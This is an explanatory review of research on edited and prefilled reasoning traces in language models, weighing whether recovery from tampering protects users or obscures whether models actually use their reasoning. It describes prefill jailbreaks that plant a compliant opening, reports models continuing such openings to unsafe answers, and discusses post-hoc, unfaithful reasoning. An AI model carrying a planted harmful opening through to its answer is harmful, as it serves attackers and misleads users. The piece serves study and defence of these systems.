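# Models that recover from tampered reasoning traces: a security virtue or a measurement problem

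## Reasoning traces and how a model can respond when one is edited

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is the model's reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. In it, the model may restate the question, try an approach, check a result, and start again. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the process in similar terms and adds that Claude models draw on this text to produce the final answer. OpenAI gives a similar account of its own reasoning models.

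A reasoning trace is text that someone other than the model can change before the model answers. A trace edit is any such insertion, replacement or deletion. The model sometimes carries the change through to its answer and sometimes recovers, which means it returns to the answer it would have given without the edit.

### From trace to answer, one token at a time

A language model takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem.

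Trace and answer come out of the same loop. Markers in the text show where the user's message ends, where the model's turn begins, and where the thinking starts and stops. If q is the question and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens in the model's turn, the model computes

p(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

for each new token xₜ. By the time it reaches the answer, the whole trace sits among the inputs, so the trace can influence the answer. It need not. The question is among the inputs too, and a model may be able to get the answer from the question alone.

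The expression does not record who wrote x₁ to xₜ₋₁. If someone stops the loop, alters a line inside the markers for the model's thinking and restarts the loop, the model computes the next token from the altered line exactly as it would from a line it had produced. In this sense, the model treats inserted text as its own earlier words. It has no separate copy of the original line to compare with the altered one.

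The position of the inserted text matters a good deal. In *RFEval*, a benchmark built on flawed reasoning, Han, Lee and Do (2026) insert the flawed passage directly after the markers that open the model's turn and its thinking. They could not easily do this with closed models, so they tried supplying the passage in a separate turn of the conversation, but the models often mistook it for something the user had said.

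A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue. It can open the reasoning trace or the visible reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use both kinds in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, and also fabricate complete earlier replies. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 normally picks indie games when asked to choose between them and blockbusters. The researchers start its reasoning with a passage that is increasingly favorable to blockbusters and stops mid-sentence, so the model has to continue from there.

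Even without an author label, a model could in principle notice an edit from clues such as odd wording or an out-of-character opinion. Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell its own text from text that someone else has supplied or altered.

### Who can edit a trace

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can edit its reasoning trace, because the developer has published the trained parameters and the person running the model controls every token that goes in. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) have each of nine open-weight models solve a problem. They split the trace into steps at the blank lines and pick a point 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through. They then alter the step at that point (or, in one variant, reword the whole trace up to it), delete everything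 after it, and let the same model resume. They generate eight separate continuations from each altered trace, because the model samples tokens at random and one run could be misleading.

Some companies also allow this through a hosted interface. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a test feature that lets the user supply the model's chain of thought in the last message. Moonshot AI's *Use Partial Mode Feature of Kimi API* explains how to make Kimi K3.1 Pro continue from a given opening. In thinking mode, the user also sends reasoning text with it. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accept prefills on OpenRouter, which resells access to models from many developers.

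The large American developers have closed most of these routes. Customers could rewrite a model's earlier reasoning because their software commonly stores the conversation, including that reasoning, and sends it back with each request. Anthropic now returns at most a summary of the trace, along with a signature that contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Its servers use the signature to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning, and customers may not edit or rearrange the reasoning blocks in the latest reply. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning, and customers pass back an item they cannot read. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar scheme for Gemini, in which developers must generally return the encrypted signature exactly as they received it.

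Anthropic has also restricted prefilling of the visible reply, which it used to recommend. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "powerful technique" for steering format and skipping preambles. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude 4.6 and later models reject any request that prefills the final reply. Earlier models reject such requests when thinking is on.

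The newest restriction also covers what comes before the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block of reasoning on the latest models is valid only if the instructions, tools and messages before it are unchanged. If a customer changes any of them, the request can fail, or the server can drop the reasoning. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created since August 31, 2026. In a support article with the same title, Anthropic says the rule is meant to prevent distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's reasoning. A user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt the block and print it. The rule also protects against people who want to steer the model, but this is a side effect.

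Because of these restrictions, researchers outside the companies who edit real traces work almost entirely with open-weight models, and Han and colleagues put their results on closed models in an appendix. Wang and colleagues did test closed models, but where an interface refused a prefilled trace, they wrote an imitation thinking block into the visible reply. Results obtained that way may or may not carry over to the private trace. The developers hold the weights, so they face none of these limits.

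### One problem and four responses

One of the problems that von Recum and colleagues use runs as follows. Putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. What is the original? Call it N. Putting a 5 in front adds 500, so

500 + N = 9N − 12, hence 8N = 512 and N = 64.

The answer checks out: 564 is 12 less than 576.

Now suppose that the model's trace has reached the equation, and an editor turns the minus into a plus, deletes whatever came after, and lets the model resume. The trace now reads

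500 + N = 9N + 12, which leads to 8N = 488 and N = 61.

That answer fails the check, since 561 is not 12 less than 549. The original question is still unaltered above the trace, so a model that rereads it has enough information to find the error.

Four things can happen.

| Response | What the model writes after the edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the edit | "So 8N = 488, and N = 61." | 61 |
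| Stated recovery | "The number is 12 less, so the sign should be minus. 8N = 512." | 64 |
| Silent recovery | Nothing that rejects the wrong equation | 64 |
| It derails or stops | Repetition, a change of subject, or no finished answer | None, or an unrelated number |

Silent recovery can take more than one form. The model may copy the wrong equation and then write 8N = 512, which does not follow from it. Or it may reach 61 in the trace and then give 64 as its answer. In both cases the model leaves the wrong equation uncorrected, and a reader who checked the algebra would find a gap between that equation and the answer.

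The line between stated and silent recovery is less clear than the table suggests. Models often write short expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues track closely. A model might write "wait", set up the correct equation from scratch, and never mention the sign. Han and colleagues would not count this as a stated recovery, because they treat a change of position as explained only if the later text identifies the faulty premise or step. Under a looser rule, the same output would count as stated, so the share of recoveries classed as silent depends partly on the rule used.

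A model can also say that a step is wrong without recognizing that someone else wrote it. It can correct the sign as a person would correct a mistake in their own notes. Wang and colleagues therefore measure both detection and resistance. Detection is the model's ability to identify tampered text when asked. Resistance is its tendency to move back toward its usual behavior, whether or not it says that someone else wrote the text.

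Recovery means returning to the model's usual answer, which may be wrong. If a model would have answered 46 without the edit, it recovers by answering 46, even if that is wrong. Von Recum and colleagues avoid this complication by keeping only problems that all their models solve correctly. Preference questions have no right answer, so Wang and colleagues ask each one in seven rewordings and keep it only if the model makes the same choice every time. Without a baseline like these, ordinary variation between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

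Derailment is easy to miss in a study's results. Han and colleagues exclude outputs that are empty, cut off, or longer than 32,768 tokens, so derailments that produce such outputs don't affect their results. Von Recum and colleagues count how many of the eight continuations reach the correct answer, so a derailed continuation lowers the model's score.

### Text the model could have written

An edit can look more or less like the model's own work. Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) illustrates this with Llama and Qwen, two families of open-weight models that give similar-sounding replies to the same question. Llama's own reply is on-policy when Llama continues it, but if researchers put Qwen's reply in Llama's turn and have Llama continue that, the text is off-policy,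 even though a human reader might hardly see a difference.

Edits can be off-policy to different degrees. The model assigns a probability to every token, whoever supplied it, and a token's surprise is usually measured as −log p(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which grows as that probability falls. A flipped sign in otherwise unchanged algebra may be only mildly surprising, because a model could make that slip itself. One of the seven edits that von Recum and colleagues try inserts a paragraph from Wikipedia. In their printed example, the algebra is followed by a passage about the federal government's limited power to end slavery, which hardly any model would have written there. A model that recovers from a strongly off-policy edit may be responding to the strangeness of the text rather than to any error in it.

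An edit meant to introduce an error can also fail to contain one. Researchers usually have another language model write the edits because they need thousands. For the problem about the 5, von Recum and colleagues print a sample "wrong continuation" that says the new number is 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original. That equation is correct, so a model that continues from it to the answer, 64, had no error to recover from.

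### Attack and test

One of the two main reasons people edit traces is to steer the model in an attack. The attacker usually begins the model's turn with words it would not have produced, such as the opening of a helpful reply to a request it would otherwise refuse, and relies on the model to continue in the same way. Wang and colleagues trace such attacks to 2023. In the worked example, the attacker wants the model to answer 61.

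Some tests supply the beginning of a course of misconduct and check whether the model continues it. Others check whether the model uses its reasoning trace at all. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave this second kind a standard form, in which the tester puts a mistake into the trace and sees whether the final answer changes. This tests dependence, the degree to which the trace's content causes the answer. Researchers care about dependence because of a broader property, faithfulness, which is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Studies define faithfulness differently. Lanham and colleagues require the trace to accurately represent the process behind the answer, while Han and colleagues require a consistent line from trace to answer and evidence that changing the reasoning has an effect.

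For someone defending the model, stated and silent recovery both defeat the attack, because the user still gets the right answer, 64. Stated recovery also leaves a useful record that something was wrong.

The tester has more trouble interpreting the same 64. If the model had answered 61, the tester could conclude that the equation in the trace helped to produce the answer. An unchanged answer suggests that the model was not using its trace, but in a stated recovery that conclusion may well be wrong, because the model corrected the bad equation in writing and may have computed 64 from the corrected line. Silent recovery is harder to interpret. The model may have settled on 64 before it reached the equation, in which case the trace had no effect on the answer, or it may have used the trace and corrected the sign without writing the correction down. A test that records only answers cannot distinguish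 between these two cases.

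## The view that recovery protects the model

The simplest view is that recovery is good because people act on a model's final answer, so that answer is what counts. A trace that runs to thousands of tokens will often go wrong somewhere. An attacker may have planted the bad step, a web search the model ran while reasoning may have returned something false, or the model may have made the mistake itself. The model often can't identify the cause, and on this view it doesn't have to, as long as it can abandon a bad line of reasoning, whatever caused it.

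In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) base their case for this view on how developers train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct final response, and the model practices on reasoning it began itself. In use, it may have to continue from reasoning that is already wrong. Peng and colleagues don't expect models to learn to recover from such reasoning without practice, and they first measured how badly models cope with it.

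### Models tend to follow a bad opening

Peng and colleagues tested six models on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The safety score is the percentage of final responses that GPT-4o judged safe. Five of the six were R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. The researchers took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe R1-Distill model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B), and made every model continue from them. They then did the same with reasoning from the safest R1-Distill model, which has 32 billion parameters.

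| Model | Safety score, no prefill | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

The unsafe opening cut the average score of the four larger R1-Distill models from 58 to 37, which the paper reports as a relative fall of 36.4 percent. The 32B model lost the most and ended below half its usual score. When the 1.5B and 32B models continued from their own openings, their scores moved by about two points or less, so the restart itself had little effect.

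Qwen3-4B is the safest model in the table when no opening is inserted, but it lost 11 points even with the opening from the less safe 32B model. The weaker R1-Distill models gained from the same text. The models seem to have taken on the quality of the text they continued, whether it was better or worse than their own.

Scores fell less in the same test on math problems. The four larger R1-Distill models lost between one and seven points when given an opening from the 1.5B model. One likely reason is that the 1.5B model solves 78 percent of these problems, so many of its openings probably contained no mistake.

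All of these are fairly small open-weight models. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports that injected reasoning alone succeeded about 0 percent of the time against three recent commercial models, though the rate reached 99 percent on some when it was combined with other tampering.

### Practicing recovery during training

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues propose RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), which adds misleading openings to reinforcement learning. Their training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and 3,000 math problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests come with a misleading 500-word prefill, which goes along with harmful requests and leans toward refusing harmless ones. The other requests and all the math problems have no prefill.

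The model writes 16 continuations for each prompt, each consisting of the rest of the trace and a final response. Automatic scorers then give every continuation a reward. A safety classifier scores the responses to harmful requests, another model checks whether harmless requests got real help, and math answers have to match the known solution. If Rᵢ is the reward for continuation i, its advantage is

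Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training makes a continuation's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. If most continuations follow an unsafe prefill to an unsafe response and a few recover, those few get higher rewards, so the update favors recovery. If all 16 continuations fail, or all 16 do well, the method has nothing to compare and drops the prompt.

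The update covers only the tokens after the prefill. The model did not generate the first 500 words, so the method treats them as fixed context and does not reward or penalize the model for them. The model learns to continue from a bad start.

The reward depends only on the request and the final response. This applies the view's own standard, although critics object that such a reward can leave the reasoning trace unsafe.

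The baseline below is DAPO, the same reinforcement learning method applied to the same prompts without prefills. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Llama-8B, DAPO | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, DAPO | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with an unsafe opening | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
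| Jailbreaks (Fortress) | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Help with harmless requests (XSTest) | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Help with harmless requests (Fortress) | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Math (MATH500) | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The paper's headline gains are 12.3 percent on direct harmful requests, 21.0 percent on jailbreaks and 7.8 percent on over-refusal. These too are relative figures, equal to about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain on direct harmful requests comes from the test with an unsafe opening, since DAPO had already brought scores on plain harmful requests close to 100. The over-refusal gain partly makes up for a drop under DAPO. Before any of this training, the Llama model helped with 90.4 percent of the XSTest requests. DAPO lowered that to 78.0 percent, and RECAP brought it back to 91.9.

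The jailbreak results are the best evidence for the view, because nobody tampered with the trace in those tests. Training the model to recover from bad openings also helped it handle requests that disguise their purpose. Human annotators who rescored 250 responses found a similar gap, rating 92.8 percent safe under RECAP and 82.0 percent under DAPO.

Peng and colleagues also tried attacks designed to defeat RECAP. In one, the attacker controls the entire trace and the model must respond without adding any reasoning. The two models responded safely 98.1 and 96.5 percent of the time with RECAP, against 70.3 and 73.5 percent with DAPO. These safe responses can't come from correcting the trace, so RECAP must also have changed how the model answers after unsafe reasoning. Another attack tries again after each recovery. Over three rounds, RECAP's score fell from 98.7 to 97.4, while DAPO's fell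 from 79.2 to 69.7. Against five prompt-based attacks that neither method had trained on, RECAP scored between 79 and 88, so about one in eight to one in five attempts still worked.

The traces changed as well. On WildJailbreak, again with no prefill, the RECAP model reconsidered its own reasoning in 74.2 percent of cases and the DAPO model in 43.9 percent. With an unsafe opening, the model first did so in the first quarter of its own text 31 percent of the time and in the last quarter 12 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the model does more than detect where the inserted text ends. On harmful requests with an unsafe opening, the 14B model's traces were only slightly longer under RECAP, averaging 203 tokens compared with 196 under DAPO.

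In further runs on the Llama model, the results depended on the type, share and length of the prefills. Training with safe openings instead of unsafe ones left the model less safe than training with no prefills, presumably because it could earn its reward by going along with the text. In these runs only the harmful requests had prefills. The WildJailbreak score rose from 79.3 to 85.8 as the share of them with prefills went from half to three quarters, then fell to 80.4 when all of them had one, which gave the model no practice at starting its own reasoning well on such requests. The model also became less helpful on harmless requests as the share rose, so the researchers settled on half. Openings of 700 words did worse than openings of 500.

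### How well models recover without such training

Many reasoning models can already recover from a single bad step. The main evidence comes from cut-and-resume experiments by von Recum and colleagues on models of up to 32 billion parameters. They tested seven edits, of which two should be harmless (a correct step from another model and a rewording of the trace so far), two add noise (random characters and a Wikipedia paragraph), and three are meant to mislead (a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the first sentence of reasoning about an unrelated topic). The researchers used 600 math, 231 science and 326 logic problems. Their main measure counts a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reach the correct answer, whether or not the text rejects the edit.

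Most models had recovery rates close to the maximum on most edits. For edits 30 percent of the way through the trace, the rate was 99.3 percent for QwQ-32B, 94.0 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 65.3 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Edits near the start did more damage than later ones. On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8 percent after one wrong step to 99.1 percent after five, and the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 63.4 to 45.6 percent.

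These rates apply only to problems that all nine models had solved. Problems the weakest model can solve are easy for the strongest, and the part of the trace above the edit came from a correct solution. So the high rates show that models can get back to an answer they could easily reach anyway, and the rates may be much lower on problems near the limit of a model's ability. For the smallest model, the rate could instead be too low. Solving a problem once doesn't guarantee solving it in five out of eight runs, so some of its failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

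Von Recum and colleagues treat expressions of doubt as central to recovery. They had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit suggested a problem with the earlier reasoning. In untouched traces, 15.3 percent of sentences did. The share jumped right after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended in the correct answer.

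That is a correlation, and the labels are imperfect. Two of the ten largest groups of sentences labelled as doubtful were ordinary working about periodic functions and greatest common divisors. A better test is to add doubt and see whether it helps. When the researchers put the word "Wait" after an edit in the logic problems, recovery from an unrelated sentence near the start of the trace rose by 20.5 points. Recovery from a wrong step rose by less than one point at every position, perhaps because most models had little room to improve.

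Rewording did the most consistent harm, even though the meaning should have stayed the same. The language model that reworded the traces removed much of the hesitation, leaving doubt in only 6.8 percent of sentences. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in 7.6 percent. Seven of the nine wrote traces that were 22 to 62 percent shorter than usual, and accuracy fell. Lost content may explain part of this, because GPT-5.1 judged that 7 percent of a sample of reworded math traces no longer matched the originals. The rewording also covered everything up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed a single step. Even so, if a model's protection depends on a hesitant writing style that an editor can remove, that weakens the case that recovery protects the model.

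Recovery also takes computing time. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote traces that were 9 to 32 percent longer than the originals. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces grew about fivefold, but they did so after a correct step too, so the error can't be the reason. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made traces at least 53 percent longer, and up to 665 percent longer for the 1.5B model.

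In a last experiment, one model began the trace and another took over after the edit. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1 percent of the time from traces that the 1.5B model had begun, almost as often as from its own. The 1.5B model recovered 67.1 percent of the time from traces begun by QwQ-32B, compared with 65.3 percent from its own. Recovery depended almost entirely on which model finished the trace. This is encouraging for the view that recovery protects the model, since it suggests that protection improves as models do. The same result would also be expected if a strong model simply solves the problem again from the question.

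### When the bad text comes first

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got much worse results. They put unhelpful text at the start of the trace and let the model continue. The text was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the question. They tested R1-Distill models from 7 to 70 billion parameters on math, science and coding questions, and ran some of the tests on two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep.

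Without any inserted text, the R1-Distill models averaged above 70 percent accuracy. Every kind of inserted text lowered their scores, and in the worst case a model lost 92 percent of its original accuracy. When the researchers asked the larger models whether the irrelevant text addressed the question, the models almost always answered correctly that it didn't, but this ability to recognize bad reasoning did not carry over to recovering from it.

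Larger models did no better, and often worse, when the irrelevant text was short (the first tenth of a full trace). The smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In a jailbreak test with harmful text in the trace, the smallest model in each of the three families was also the most resistant. Larger R1-Distill models resisted better when the attack was in the user's message, so the weakness is specific to text in the model's own reasoning.

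Yang and colleagues read 60 outputs from the 70B model to see what separated success from failure after short irrelevant text. In 16 of the 30 successes, the model noticed that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its visible response, and five were lucky guesses. In 28 of the 30 failures, it continued with the unrelated topic. It expressed doubt in 29 of the failures, but it was checking details of the wrong problem. So doubt is not enough for recovery; the model also has to return to the original question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions or full-length reasoning about an altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models still reached only about half their normal accuracy or less.

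The two studies share several models, so the set-ups probably account for most of the disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues let the model get at least a tenth of the way through a correct solution before they changed anything. By then it had usually restated the question and made a sound start, and most edits altered a single step. In Yang and colleagues' study, the model had written nothing before the inserted text, which could be a complete argument with a final answer. They also kept questions that their models sometimes fail. For the wrong solutions, they used only questions that a 1.5B model got wrong at least once in five tries, which favors harder ones.

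Von Recum and colleagues consider a misleading opening less realistic, and closer to a prompt attack, because it doesn't use the model's own trace. This objection is fair if the concern is a model's own mistakes, but weaker if the concern is attackers, who have no reason to be realistic. The two sets of results also agree on EXAONE Deep. Reasoning about an unrelated topic was particularly disruptive for EXAONE-Deep-32B in the first study, and EXAONE Deep is one of the families in which larger models did worse in the second.

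A model can also fail to answer at all. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) altered digits in the final result of a correct solution, showed the solution to several models as their own previous thinking, and asked the question again. DeepSeek-R1 often adopted the altered result, in one case after doing nearly all of the multiplication correctly. The models caught larger alterations more easily. On three of six word problems, however, R1 reasoned for a while and then stopped without answering. Cui and colleagues describe this as a security vulnerability, but they found that the tampering was not the main trigger, since R1 could stop in the same way when the prompt contained its earlier reasoning unaltered. The text was also in the user's message, where R1 does not treat it as a trace to continue. The finding covers only one early reasoning model and a handful of problems,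 but a model that stops has failed by the view's own standard, because its user has no answer to act on.

### A model's own mistakes

Most of these experiments use text that someone else chose. If the view is right, models should also recover from their own mistakes, including on problems they find hard. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a small test with Qwen3-4B. The researchers collected traces in which the model had failed problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each, with no inserted text. In the traces they plot, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at later cuts and stayed low.

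Von Recum and colleagues found that early edits did the most harm. The two results are compatible because a late edit to a correct trace leaves a lot of good work before it for the model to fall back on, while a late cut in a failed trace leaves a lot of bad work, so the model has to abandon most of what it has written.

Training can help here too. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took math problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B almost always solves and found its rare failed attempts. They cut each one at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, and ran reinforcement learning from there. The model produced these wrong starts itself, unlike the openings in RECAP.

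To test the result, Kim and colleagues had models continue from the first 30 percent of a wrong solution. Compared with starting fresh, the original model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points, and the accuracy of the model trained on wrong starts fell by 6.5. A third model, trained on new problems of medium difficulty, was about as accurate overall as the one trained on wrong starts but lost 16.9 points. The improvement in recovery therefore came from practice with wrong starts rather than general skill.

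The training made the model rely less on the reasoning already in its trace, even when that reasoning was right. Given the first 30 percent of a correct solution, the original model gained 20.0 points and the trained model only 12.1. Anyone who judges a model by its answers would still favor the training, since average accuracy across five math benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 44.5 percent.

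## The view that recovery hides whether the model uses its reasoning

Recovery makes it harder for researchers to tell whether an answer depends on the trace. If they insert a mistake and the answer stays the same, the model may have corrected the mistake, or it may not have used the trace at all. On this view, researchers learn less from the mistake-insertion test as models get better at recovering.

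### The test and its first results

Lanham and colleagues designed the test to detect what they call post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model that Anthropic had trained on human ratings of its replies. The model reasoned because the prompt told it to think step by step, so it was not a reasoning model in today's sense. Its traces averaged four sentences.

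The researchers collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence in a trace, deleted everything after it, and let the original model continue from the mistake. They then prompted it for the single most likely answer. In one example, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. The inserted mistake changed the 24 to 20. The model then calculated 6 percent, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67 percent.

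In a companion test, the trace was cut off after each sentence in turn, and the model had to answer immediately. If it gave its usual answer after the first of five sentences, the other four had apparently made no difference.

In the table, the scores for the two tests run from 0 (the answer never changed) to 1 (it always changed). Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions of the cut or mistake. Accuracy is in percent.

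| Benchmark | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
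| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Lanham and colleagues took a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. By that standard, the model relied heavily on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. The scores did not simply follow how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the trace added only one point of accuracy, yet the scores were the second highest. The researchers warned that no single test was conclusive, because they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

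This model clearly did not correct every mistake, or the scores for inserted mistakes would have been near zero even on AQuA. The test may have worked fairly well on the kind of model it was designed for.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used the test to compare three ways of getting a model to reason. The model had the same base as Claude 1.3 and answered 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. In the first method, it wrote an ordinary trace. In the second, it split the question into subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context without seeing the original question.

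The researchers corrupted three randomly chosen steps in each trace, one at a time, and had the model regenerate the rest. The answer changed in 9.6 percent of cases with ordinary traces, 28.7 percent when the model answered subquestions in one text, and 33.6 percent with factored decomposition. They concluded that a model relies more on its reasoning when it works through subquestions.

### Two unknowns in one number

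A change rate mixes two quantities. Let D be the share of questions on which a mistake would change the answer if the model left it alone. Let R be the share of those questions on which the model corrects the mistake. Then

observed change rate ≈ D(1 − R).

A hypothetical model that depends on its trace for 90 percent of questions and corrects 90 percent of the mistakes has a change rate of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. A second model that depends on its trace for only 10 percent of questions and corrects none of the mistakes has a change rate of 10 percent. The test gives them nearly equal scores, and the second appears slightly more dependent on its trace.

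The formula holds only if every edit contains a real mistake, a correction always restores the original answer, and nothing else changes the answer. Real experiments meet none of these conditions. Lanham and colleagues judged that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80 percent of the time. If exactly 80 percent of the edits were real mistakes, the first model's rate would drop from 9 to 7.2 percent. Random variation between runs raises the rate, because some answers change for reasons unrelated to the edit. These complications add unknowns and don't help separate D from R.

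The formula sets a lower limit on dependence. If the change rate is c, then D = c/(1 − R), which can be anything from c to 1. A change rate of 60 percent means the answer depends on the trace for at least 60 percent of questions, apart from chance changes. A rate of 9.6 percent is compatible with any dependence from 9.6 to 100 percent. So a high rate is good evidence that the model uses its trace. The claim that reasoning is post-hoc rests on low rates, which are poor evidence that the model doesn't use its trace.

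The results on subquestions may be an example of this problem. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also ran the truncation test, in which the model answers immediately and cannot write a correction. Sensitivity to truncation was 10.8 for ordinary traces, 11.7 for subquestions in one text and 20.5 for factored decomposition. The first two scores are close, and those two methods differed widely only when the model could continue after a mistake.

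One explanation is that the two formats differ more in R than in D. Free prose lets a model go back over a doubtful step, while a fixed series of questions and answers gives it less chance to. The change rates can't confirm this, because they don't show what the model wrote after each mistake. For factored decomposition, the higher truncation score suggests that dependence did increase.

### Total and direct effects

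A change rate measures the total effect of an edit, including everything the model writes differently afterwards. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets out the distinction for AI agents that act in several steps. It credits the idea to the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland and the formal version to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If Y is the outcome of interest, such as the probability of a wrong answer, then

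total effect = Y(step changed, later steps rewritten) − Y(original run)

direct effect = Y(step changed, later steps held fixed) − Y(original run)

mediated effect = total effect − direct effect.

In the problem about the 5, an editor turns a minus sign into a plus, and the wrong equation leads to 61 instead of 64. If the model continues, writes that the sign should be minus, and answers 64, the total effect on the answer is zero. If the editor changes the sign but keeps the original later lines, which end in N = 64, the model will probably copy the last line and answer 64 again. The direct effect is then also zero, and so is the mediated effect.

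Yet the model used its trace. It wrote the sentence about the sign because it had read the plus sign and compared it with the question. If Y were "the next sentence rejects the sign" instead of "the answer is wrong", the total effect would be large. A step that a model reads and rejects has influenced its reasoning, even though the answer is the same.

Holding the later steps fixed doesn't solve the problem, because an early step normally acts on the answer through later ones. A trace can also state the same result twice. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. They put its traces into a standard form that gives the final sum in two consecutive sentences. The answer never changed when they altered the sum in the second sentence alone, but it changed 99.2 percent of the time when they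 altered both.

Another option is to stop the model from writing more reasoning after the edit, so that it can't correct the error in writing. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly alters the numbers in a step and makes the model answer early. It classifies steps with little effect on that answer as "decorative". This comes close to measuring a step's direct effect on the answer.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that letting a model write more before it answers can make a big difference. The researchers tested six open-weight reasoning models by adding an unsupported wrong conclusion to the end of a finished trace. The model then either answered at once or wrote an explanation first. The figures below are for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

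| Model | Gave the planted answer, answering at once | Gave the planted answer, after an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.8% | 23.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 71.9% | 41.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40.5% | 17.4% |
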